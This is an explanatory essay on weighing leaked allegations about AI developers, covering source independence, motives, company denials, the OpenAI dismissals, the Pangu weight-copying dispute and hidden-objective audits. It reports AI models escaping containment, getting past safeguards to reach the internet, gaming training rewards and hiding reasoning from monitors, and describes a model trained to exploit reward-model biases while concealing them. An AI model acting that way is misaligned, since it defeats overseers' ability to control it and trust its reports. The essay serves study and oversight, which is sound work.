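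Each document in a leak needs its own checks. Newton gives the example of the emails that Russian military intelligence leaked two days before the final vote in France's 2017 presidential election. Some were real and some were fake, and the real ones made the fakes more believable.

### When several sources count as one

Sources have a common origin when they all repeat the same person, document or rumour. If Platformer, The Verge and Hard Reset had each reported that an Uber engineer had confirmed the allegations, readers might have counted three confirmations, but all three would have rested on one person with a chatbot.

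The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) explained when agreement adds weight in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A hundred followers add nothing to the guru's word, because they would agree with the guru whether the guru was right or wrong. Goldman thought the same of people who uncritically repeat a rumour. For two sources, S₁ and S₂, and a claim C, the combined likelihood ratio is:

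[P(S₁ | C) / P(S₁ | not C)] × [P(S₂ | S₁ and C) / P(S₂ | S₁ and not C)]

The second factor is the weight that S₂ adds once the assessor has heard S₁. For one of the guru's followers, it is 1. But Goldman didn't require sources to be completely independent. A second source adds some weight if they are at all more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an employee heard the story from the insider but has also read the test log, and would repeat the story 90% of the time if it is true and 45% of the time if it is false. This employee adds a factor of 2.

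Suppose now that a reporter approaches five more employees in the running case, and all five say that the managers deliberately left the finding out. Each would say so with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the five are independent, the assessor multiplies:

*0.6⁵ / 0.2⁵ = 0.07776 / 0.00032 = 243*

If they have a common origin and speak or stay silent together, they count as one source:

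*0.6 / 0.2 = 3*

The assessor usually doesn't know which is right. If there is a 10% chance of a common origin, the assessor has to average the probabilities before dividing:

- if the claim is true: 0.9 × 0.07776 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.1300
- if the claim is false: 0.9 × 0.00032 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0203
- likelihood ratio: 0.1300 / 0.0203 = 6.4

The ratio is far closer to 3 than to 243, even though the assessor is 90% sure that the five people are independent. If the claim is false, five independent people would all make the same mistake only once in 3,125 times. A shared rumour is much more likely to produce the same five statements, and it accounts for about 99% of the 0.0203 probability of getting them when the claim is false.

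The email had brought the claim to 31%, or odds of 4/9. The five employees raise it further:

*4/9 × 6.4 = 2.85, a probability of 74%*

This step assumes that the email and the employees are independent of each other. If all five believe the story only because they have seen the email, their accounts add no evidence and the probability stays at 31%. The reporter therefore has to ask each of them whether they have seen the email, preferably without describing it. If the assessor had not been able to check the email and had left the probability at 13%, the five employees would have raised it only to 49%.

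| Chance of a common origin | Likelihood ratio of the five accounts | Probability, starting from 31% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 99% |
| 1% | 36 | 94% |
| 10% | 6.4 | 74% |
| 50% | 3.4 | 60% |
| Certain | 3 | 57% |

Reducing the chance of a common origin from 10% to 1% would strengthen the claim more than finding extra sources would. If the reporter approached seven employees instead and all seven spoke, the ratio would fall to 4.3. Even if the claim were true, there would be less than a 3% chance that seven independent people would all be willing to speak, so their agreement looks more like the spread of a single story.

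The reporter also needs to record who didn't support the claim. Suppose an employee stays silent with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, so each silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If the reporter approached ten independent employees and only five spoke, the combined ratio would fall from 243 for the five who spoke to 243 × 0.5⁵, or about 7.6. Readers can't make this correction if a news story gives the number of sources but not the number of people the reporter contacted.

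To look for a common origin, the assessor can ask each source how they know, who first told them and when, and then draw the routes on one page. If four of the five lead back to the same lunch with the insider's colleague, the assessor has two sources at most. Shared mistakes also suggest a common origin, because independent witnesses tend to disagree about small things. If all five say that the managers met on a Tuesday but the calendar shows Wednesday, they probably got the date from the same place.

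### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Axios published a report by Mills based on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills wrote that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be safely released. If 24 sources were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio would be about 282 billion, and nobody could reasonably doubt the story. If there is a 10% chance that their claims have a common origin, the same formula gives a combined ratio of 3.

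Neither figure fits the report well, because the sources don't all vouch for the same thing. An employee who took part in the debates knows directly that colleagues are worried. Only people who ran the tests or read the results know directly whether a model hid its reasoning, and Mills doesn't say how many of the sources did either. The rest could have learned it from one internal presentation. But people at two rival companies are less likely than people on one team to have got their information from the same place.

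The allegations about models are that they have become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, that they get better at gaming the rewards used in training, and that the most advanced ones hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. The allegations about executives are vaguer. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An assessor can't check these fears and opinions until somebody names a decision that an executive made.

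Mills supports the allegations mainly with the sources' accounts. In the fullest quotation, a researcher predicts that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This prediction concerns future models and isn't evidence that a current model has deceived anyone. Mills also points to public events, including the Hugging Face attack, in which unreleased models did escape a test. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report names none of the employees and includes no reply from executives to the allegation about profits.

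The companies' replies were mostly about the pace of development. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company confirmed or denied in these replies that models hid their reasoning.

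| Allegation | Evidence in the report | What was confirmed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models are hard or impossible to contain in tests | Unnamed sources and the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI has acknowledged particular escapes, but not that containment is impossible |
| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or invent cover stories | Unnamed sources | Nothing specific |
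| Many employees think the models can't be released safely | More than two dozen people familiar with the debates | Leaders of both companies share some of the concern; the number of employees is unknown |
| Executives will choose profits over safety | Unnamed employees' fears | Nothing specific |

The report doesn't clearly allege concealment. For that, a source would have to say which test result a company withheld, and from whom. Some of the concern was already public. Anthropic's alignment lead had written on X in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

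The reactions to the report added no evidence. The next day Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, quoted four senators who wanted immediate action, including Brian Schatz, who called the alarm "nearly universal". All four were responding to the report. Representative Greg Casar more usefully suggested that the public should hear from the employees directly. Under questioning, the employees could explain what they had seen for themselves.

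Some former insiders had already spoken under their own names. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that Jacob Coxon and other former researchers testified to the New York City Council on 5 October, and that one warned that safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later". Council members could question these witnesses, whereas nobody outside Axios can question Mills's sources. But a warning that humanity may lose control doesn't confirm that a particular model hid its reasoning. Some of the witnesses may also be among Mills's sources, who include people outside the companies, so a reader can't safely treat the two groups as independent.

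On 30 November both companies made announcements that might look like confirmation. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help improve future ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

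Both a company that couldn't control its models and a cautious one that could might well take these steps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The three news stories all derive from an essay that Amodei published that day, so an assessor checking Anthropic's plans should read the essay and count it as one source. The delay may be the one that Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned to Axios, in which case it isn't new evidence.

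OpenAI provided firmer support for one allegation. According to Business Standard, the company said it had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The admission was embarrassing for OpenAI, which knew about the incident independently of Mills's sources. It makes the claim that internal models are hard to contain more believable, but provides no evidence about whether they invent cover stories.

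By 4 December the coverage had moved on to what Congress might do. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said that more powerful models are harder to oversee and understand. The institute supports compulsory audits of frontier developers. Purser's is an informed opinion from outside the companies, but Purser didn't claim to have seen the tests.

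The Axios report also makes later tips harder to assess. Since 24 November, anyone could have read that advanced models write cover stories for their monitors, and a forger could ask a chatbot to write a matching transcript. If the insider in the running case had come forward in December, the allegation about false reasoning would have been weak evidence by itself. The assessor would have had to rely on details that weren't in the article, such as the number of transcripts, the date of the tests and the name of the log.

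## Weighing the interests of accuser, accused and third parties

A real employee with a genuine document can still slant a story, and so can the company responding to it. In the running example, the email and the five employees have brought the probability that the claim is true to 74%. The assessor now has to consider what each person involved could gain by misleading the others.

### Who gains from a false claim or a false denial

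| Party | Possible gain from a false or slanted claim | Possible gain from a false denial |
|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | Customers, recruits and investors who leave the accused company | Less scrutiny, if their own models have the same problem |
| Litigants | A better settlement or verdict | The same, if they are defending the case |
| Short sellers | Profit when the accused company's share price falls | None |
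| Campaigners and politicians | Support for rules they already wanted | Protection from blame, if they had vouched for the company |
| Dismissed staff | Revenge, sympathy or compensation | Usually none, unless they took part |
| Hoaxers | Attention or amusement | None |
| Managers | An advantage over a colleague | Their jobs, and protection from lawsuits |
| Investors and staff with equity | Usually none | The value of their shares |
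| Outside evaluators | More demand for their work | Continued access to the company |

One person can have several of these interests. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit roots. OpenAI replied that he had known of and supported its for-profit plans, and that he was a direct competitor through xAI. If Musk had known of the plans, his complaint would have been weaker, but his stake in xAI was only a reason to check his claims.

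A short seller can profit from an allegation whether or not it is true. Meta's share price fell after the allegation about Llama 4, and anyone who had bet against the shares beforehand would have profited. But an accuser may have no obvious stake, like the person who wrote the food-delivery hoax.

Officials can slant claims too. When Bonta, who holds an elected post, sued OpenAI, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were cases OpenAI itself had reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Someone who heard only Bonta's phrase could easily have thought there had been 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

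### What a motive changes

A motive weakens bare testimony because it makes the testimony more likely when the claim is false. Suppose that a witness with nothing to gain would say that managers hid a finding 60% of the time if they did and 10% of the time if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is 6. Now suppose that the witness is suing the company, and that the assessor sees a 30% chance that this person would accuse the managers whatever had happened:

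- if the claim is true: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72
- if the claim is false: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37
- likelihood ratio: 0.72 / 0.37 = 1.9

The disinterested witness would raise a claim from 10% to 40%, and the litigant would raise it only to 18%.

If the litigant instead produces an email with a valid DKIM signature, the motive hardly affects whether the email is genuine, because wanting revenge doesn't make a signature easier to forge. The motive may still affect which emails the litigant hands over, so the assessor should ask for the whole exchange.

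Truthful people often have motives as well. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 successful cases had a grudge, so an assessor who ignored everyone with a grudge would have rejected at least ten of them. Managers may have caused the grudge by punishing an employee for an accurate complaint.

Some accusers act against their own interests. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given up equity in OpenAI to be free to criticise it. Someone who makes such a sacrifice probably believes the criticism, but can still be wrong about the facts. An employee who keeps the equity and defends the company may be sincere too, though an assessor has less evidence of that sincerity.

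### How much an interested speaker can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a biased speaker can convey when the speaker faces no penalty for lying and the listener can't check what they hear. Suppose an incident's severity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and an accuser always wants the assessor to think it is 0.1 worse than it is. If the assessor believed exact figures, the accuser would overstate the severity by 0.1. The assessor would realise this and stop believing the figures.

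The accuser can still report honestly using two vague words, "minor" for a severity below 0.3 and "serious" for one above it. The assessor takes each word to mean the middle of its range, 0.15 for "minor" and 0.65 for "serious". An accuser who has seen an incident of exactly 0.3 wants the assessor to believe its severity is 0.4, which is equally far from both figures. The accuser does better by saying "minor" for anything milder and "serious" for anything worse, and so never gains by lying.

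If the accuser's bias is b, the boundary between the two words is at:

*1/2 − 2b*

The boundary falls to 0 when b reaches 0.25, and at that bias or higher the accuser can convey nothing. A less biased speaker can use more words. The maximum number of words, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, so a bias of 0.05 allows three. A company that wants incidents to seem 0.1 milder than they are has its boundary at 0.7, so when its spokesperson calls an incident "minor", the assessor should allow for any severity up to 0.7.

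This result assumes that the assessor knows the size and direction of the bias, which may not be true at an AI company. A dismissed researcher, for example, may want revenge or the job back. Lying also has consequences there, since SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and an insider who invents a story may lose a career. People who would face consequences for lying can convey more than the model allows, especially through statements that somebody can check later.

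### When accusations support one another

Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, asked, with sexual misconduct in mind, how the public can believe an accuser when there is no hard evidence and a libeller would gain as much as a real victim. Their answer depends on offenders repeating the offence, which gives a real victim more reason than a libeller to expect that other victims exist and may speak up.

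Suppose that an accuser loses 1 unit by making an accusation and gains 3 if somebody else supports it. A real victim who sees a 50% chance of support expects to gain 0.5 (0.5 × 3 − 1), while a libeller who sees a 20% chance expects to lose 0.4. Only the victim speaks, which gives the public a reason to believe whoever does.

Lee and Suen also explain why true accusations often come late and why people reasonably give late ones less weight. With these numbers, a victim who sees less than a one in three chance of support will wait for someone else to go first. But once another accusation is public, a libeller can also expect support and may join in. Employees who came forward after the Axios report of November 2026 could expect that support whether or not their stories were true.

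An employee of an AI company may report late for more ordinary reasons, such as a confidentiality agreement, shares they don't yet own or a lawyer's advice to wait. The assumption that offences are repeated may also be wrong. Managers who left one finding out of one summary may never do it again, in which case an honest insider would have no reason to expect a second accuser.

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows how accusations can become almost worthless as evidence. In one case, a court adds up the accusations against a manager, convicts once it thinks that at least one is probably true, and punishes severely. The manager will then commit at most one offence, to avoid creating two witnesses. An employee who sees that offence can infer that probably nobody else has seen one. They expect to be the only accuser and to suffer retaliation,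 so they hesitate to report it. An employee who dislikes the manager but has seen no offence has more reason to think that a colleague has a real complaint, and so is more willing to make an accusation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel have also modelled the threat of retaliation.

As the punishment grows, honest witnesses become more hesitant and dishonest ones bolder, so accusations become nearly as common against innocent managers as against guilty ones (their likelihood ratio approaches 1). Pei and Strulovici find that a lighter punishment can make reports more informative and deter more offences. Judging each accusation separately also solves the problem, even if the punishment is severe.

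Pei and Strulovici's result differs from Lee and Suen's because of what one offence implies about others. Honest accusers can expect support if an offence makes further witnesses more likely, but not if it makes them less likely. In the running case, up to 60 employees could open the same test log, so an honest insider has better reason to expect support than someone inventing a claim. But managers could bring the situation closer to Pei and Strulovici's by showing each employee only part of the evidence.

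An assessor, like a court, can make the mistake of relying on the number of accusers. If ten people complain about a company but none of the complaints is convincing on its own, an editor who publishes because there are ten of them gives weak accusations more weight than they deserve. The editor should ask for at least one allegation that the evidence supports independently of the others.

### Misleading with true findings

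A company can mislead people without making false statements. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2020) modelled this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, drawing on the tobacco industry's methods. Scientists in the model test two options and share their results with each other. Policymakers run no tests. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who wants them to choose the worse option.

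The propagandist does not forge any results. In one version, they pass on only those of the scientists' results that happen to favour the worse option. In another, they pay for their own studies and publish only the ones that favour it. In many simulations, the scientists settled on the right answer while the policymakers became confident of the wrong one.

Small studies help a propagandist who can choose which results to publish, because their results vary more by chance. Suppose a model gives false accounts of its reasoning in 60% of test runs, and its developer wants to report a figure below 50%. If the developer makes 100 runs and has to report them together, it has about a 2% chance of getting such a figure. If it divides them into ten batches of ten and can choose which batch to publish, its chance is 84%. The published batch would be genuine, and an outsider who checked it would find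 no mistake.

Accusers can select evidence too. The insider in the running case relies on 12 transcripts in which the model appears to contradict itself. Suppose an honest model would appear to do this once in every 1,000 transcripts. If the testers produced 200 transcripts, the expected number of apparent contradictions would be 0.2, so 12 would be remarkable. If they produced 12,000, about 12 would be expected by chance. The insider may never have seen the rest, so the assessor should ask how many transcripts there were and who chose these 12.

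Outside evaluators face the same problem when a developer controls what they can publish. The nonprofit METR said in October 2026 that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from a pilot assessment, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, has since agreed terms with OpenAI that partly address this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not to redact findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, so they will at least know where evidence is missing.

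### How much the developer's reply should count

In the running case, the reporter asks the company for a reply, and a spokesperson says the allegation is false. Nearly every company would say this, so the assessor puts the chance of a flat denial at 95% if the claim is true and 98% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.97, which lowers the probability that the claim is true from 74% to 73%.

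A specific denial would be stronger evidence. Suppose the spokesperson says the company reported the finding on page 9 of the summary. The assessor thinks a concealing company would risk saying this 5% of the time, because officials could check, and an innocent one would say it 40% of the time. The ratio is 0.125, so the probability of concealment falls to 26% before anyone checks. If officials then find nothing about the transcripts on page 9, the company has made its position much worse.

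Journalists and politicians can ask questions that a flat denial doesn't answer. On 9 September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published questions to OpenAI about its agents' use of a German website. Researchers had suggested that the company knew of this by June and cut off the agents' access. The senator asked when OpenAI learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, why it hadn't disclosed those incidents, and when it told its own safety committee. OpenAI could truthfully deny that its agents had meant any harm without answering any of these questions.

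The assessor next asks the company to let an independent researcher read the complete test log. The assessor expects a refusal 90% of the time if the claim is true and 50% of the time if it is false:

- the company refuses: 2.85 × 0.9/0.5 = 5.1, a probability of 84%
- the company opens the log: 2.85 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.57, a probability of 36%

The figure falls to 36% before the researcher reads anything, because innocent companies are more willing to agree. The researcher's findings may then move it much further in either direction. This fall also depends on the company opening the whole log. If managers choose which parts to show, the assessor again faces the problem of selected findings.

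An innocent company has several reasons to refuse:

- **Trade secrets.** A test log may reveal how a model works. Even Anthropic, which promised METR's staff access close to an employee's, told its own staff not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks, as Hindustan Times reports.
- **Security.** Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that only weeks earlier the authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging discussions in an OpenAI meeting room. A company with that experience may be wary of any outsider.
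- **Privacy.** Logs and messages can contain personal information about staff or customers.
- **Legal risk.** Lawyers often advise a company that expects a lawsuit to hand over nothing voluntarily, whether or not it has anything to hide.

The assessor can test these reasons for refusing by making an offer that removes them. For example, the researcher could read the log in the company's office, under a confidentiality agreement, with details of the model's design blacked out. Suppose 80% of concealing companies and 20% of innocent ones would refuse both the full request and this offer. Another 10% of concealing companies and 30% of innocent ones would refuse the full request but accept the offer.

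| Company's reply | If the claim is true | If it is false | Probability, starting from 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | 0.95 | 0.98 | 73% |
| Opens the full log | 0.1 | 0.5 | 36% |
| Refuses the full log, before any other offer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 84% |
| Refuses the full log but accepts the limited inspection | 0.1 | 0.3 | 49% |
| Refuses both | 0.8 | 0.2 | 92% |

The limited offer is worth making because either answer would change the probability substantially. The assessor should replace the 84% with the later figure rather than multiply the evidence from the two refusals as if they were independent. The same applies if the company also declines an interview, since one lawyer may have told it to say nothing to anyone.

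A company's refusal to give information to an official may mean something different from a refusal to a reporter, because the company must obey a valid subpoena. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation by withholding information, which OpenAI disputes. If a court upholds the accusation, the ruling will support the claim that OpenAI withheld information from the state, but it will provide much less evidence about what executives knew before the Hugging Face attack.

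The complaint leaves open whether OpenAI staff noticed the signs that its agents had escaped. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" them, and notes OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Staff may have been careless if they missed the signs, but they couldn't have concealed what they hadn't noticed. If they saw the signs and ignored them, they knew more than the company has said.

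### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was examining it from outside. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The three say that OpenAI is hiding its real reasons for dismissing them, so their complaint is about the conduct of managers rather than of a model.

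The dispute followed a report in The Information on 1 September that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies having given confidential information to The Information. He had helped METR read the logs of the attack, and METR later hired him.

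OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. In a statement of 9 October, its research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published, and that the company generally keeps employment matters private (printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

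The researchers published their four-page letter on 8 October. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion with other safety researchers. Balesni went further on X, saying he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

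| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | Records that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | They mishandled sensitive information | They shared nothing confidential, and talking to METR was Korbak's job | Slack messages, surviving Signal messages and any written permissions |
| Signal | OpenAI hadn't approved its use, but this wasn't the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | The written policy, and how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal |
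| An executive's email | OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access itself | Managers told Wang that this was the reason; she says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The mail system's access records and Wang's request to remove her access |
| The real reason | Not safety concerns | The stated reasons were a pretext | Managers' messages from before the decision |

The three want to protect their reputations and had campaigned for the policies in their letter. OpenAI wants to protect its designs, discourage leaks and avoid appearing to punish dissent. METR, which might know something about Korbak's messages, depends on OpenAI for access and declined to comment to NPR.

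OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information, the rule or the date of any breach. Privacy is a fair reason not to tell the public, but it doesn't explain why, by the researchers' account, the company gave them no written explanation. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them directly with any specific concerns. Lawyers may have advised the company not to do so in case of a lawsuit, so the lack of a written explanation is only weak evidence of a pretext.

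The researchers haven't shown that OpenAI acted because of their views. Those who used disappearing messages also lost a record that might have cleared them, but such messages are so common among security-conscious people that an assessor shouldn't infer much from their use.

Both accounts may be partly true, because a manager can find a real breach and use it to get rid of a critic. An assessor could ask what happened to other employees who did the same things. The investigators questioned more people than they dismissed. If some of those who kept their jobs had also used Signal with outsiders, the charge of pretext would be stronger, unless the three had done something worse.

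OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the statement is almost no evidence that it did. He suggests that OpenAI would have to give something up to convince its staff that they can speak safely. He also recalls Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. His case is some reason to take the charge of pretext seriously, but the facts of the 2024 dismissal are also in dispute.

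The researchers worried in their letter that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November. But thezvi reports that METR's first assessment is narrower than the one it proposed and that the evaluators have no access to Slack. All three researchers called the arrangement a retreat from the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Much like the dispute over the dismissals, this one is about whether OpenAI was protecting its secrets or avoiding scrutiny.

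By late November the press had reported no finding by a court, regulator or outside investigator on why OpenAI dismissed the three, and the company still held most of the records that could show the reason.

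## Testing the model from outside and investigating inside the company

An assessor who trusts neither the accuser nor the company can try to check the facts directly. Outside researchers can test a released model, but claims about an unreleased model or what managers knew require an investigation inside the company.

### What an outside test can settle

Outside tests can help settle whether a released model behaves as alleged, whether its developer changed it without saying so, and whether it derives from somebody else's model.

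To test for a behaviour, a researcher decides beforehand what would count as an instance, sends the model a fixed set of prompts many times, and publishes the prompts so that others can repeat the test. The insider in the running case says a model gave false accounts of its reasoning. To look for this in a released model, a researcher can add a hint to a question, see whether the hint changes the answer, and check whether the model mentions the hint when it explains its answer.

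A researcher can detect a silent change only with a record of the model's behaviour from before it. Suppose that a model gives a certain answer in 120 of 200 runs in June and in 90 of 200 runs in July. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 300 such comparisons. But the developer may have changed the hidden instructions it adds to each conversation rather than the model itself.

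*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial services running Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. In 11 of the 31 cases tested, the service's answers followed a different pattern. This comparison requires access to the weights. When a developer keeps them private, outsiders can only compare the model's answers with their own records of its earlier ones.

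### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

It is easier to work out whether one model derives from another when both developers have published their weights. Huawei published its language model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, an account called HonestAGI posted a paper alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips, so if the allegation was true, the company was hiding where its model came from.

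The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), compares the models' attention parameters, the weights that control which earlier words a model draws on when it processes a new one. These weights sit in large grids, or matrices, in each of a model's layers. The method has three steps:

- calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's matrix, which measures how spread out they are
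- put these values in order from the first layer to the last, to get a curve for each model
- calculate the correlation between the two curves

If a_l and b_l are the values for layer l in the two models, and ā and b̄ are their averages, the correlation is:

*r = Σ(a_l − ā)(b_l − b̄) / √[Σ(a_l − ā)² × Σ(b_l − b̄)²]*

A result of 1 means the two curves have exactly the same shape, and a result near 0 means they have little in common. Pangu and Qwen scored 0.927 on average. Comparisons between similar models don't usually exceed 0.7, according to AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16*. The paper concludes that Huawei "upcycled" Qwen, which means copying a trained model's weights into a larger model and training the larger model further.

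This conclusion could be wrong, because two developers who choose similar designs and training methods might get similar curves without any copying. The researcher also needs to know how often unrelated models score this highly, since "usually" allows for exceptions. If 2% of unrelated pairs scored above 0.9, somebody who compared one new model with 30 others would have a 45% chance of finding at least one such score (1 − 0.98³⁰), even if the new model's developer had copied nothing.

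One of the paper's arguments is circular. The paper presents the method as robust because the pattern survived Pangu's claimed training on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). But the pattern can have survived that training only if Pangu came from Qwen, which is what the paper was meant to prove.

zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accuser also found a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei replied that it had used other developers' open-source code and followed the licences. A company can legitimately reuse the code that runs a model and still train its own weights, so the notice is only weak evidence that Huawei copied the weights. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), Huawei specifically denied copying them, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental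 training of other manufacturers' models".

The accuser's identity remains unclear. According to zhangxinyue, the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026), a later paper, cites the work under six names, led by Yoon. The analysis that HonestAGI posted on GitHub has disappeared from the site, but an archived copy survives, according to The Decoder. None of this matters much to the calculation, which anyone can repeat because Huawei published the weights. Identity matters more in news coverage of the dispute. The South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* properly discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

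Someone claiming to work at Huawei then posted a longer accusation in Chinese. According to AIWI's summary, this person alleges that a team called the Small Model Lab repeatedly passed off other companies' trained weights as Huawei's, first Qwen's and then DeepSeek-V3's, while another team struggled to train its models from scratch. The person also says they heard from colleagues that the lab tried to "wash away" traces of Qwen, partly by deliberately training on bad data.

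Because this account appeared after the paper, an outsider could have copied the main allegation from it. The team names and the claim about DeepSeek go beyond the paper, and a former employee could help check them. The claim about removing traces is second-hand. If it is true, future tests of this kind will be weaker, because a low score would no longer be good evidence that a developer who knew how to remove the traces had done nothing wrong.

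Researchers could test the same weights with other methods that *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* cites, such as HuRef, REEF and AWM. Huawei could provide better evidence by letting an independent researcher inspect its training records. If Pangu was trained from scratch, it started with random weights, so its earliest saved copies shouldn't resemble Qwen.

### Searching for a hidden objective

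In the Pangu dispute, researchers knew what to look for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective in a model without knowing beforehand what it was.

Marks and colleagues trained a model to please reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, even when this made its answers worse. The model had learned from invented documents that these graders have odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. It then added chocolate to recipes that didn't need it. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

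Four teams then played what the paper calls an auditing game:

| Access | Teams | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights and training data | 3 | 3 |
| Conversation with the model only | 1 | 0 |

The teams' methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in ways that might expose hidden behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. Outside researchers usually have only the access that the unsuccessful team had.

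One team's failure is weak evidence about what investigators can find with that level of access. If exactly one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. The game was also easier than many real investigations, because the teams had good reason to expect that there was something to find.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours that it wouldn't admit to when asked, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The agent did best with tools that only converse with the model, particularly those that use a second model to write varied prompts. Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped in some cases.

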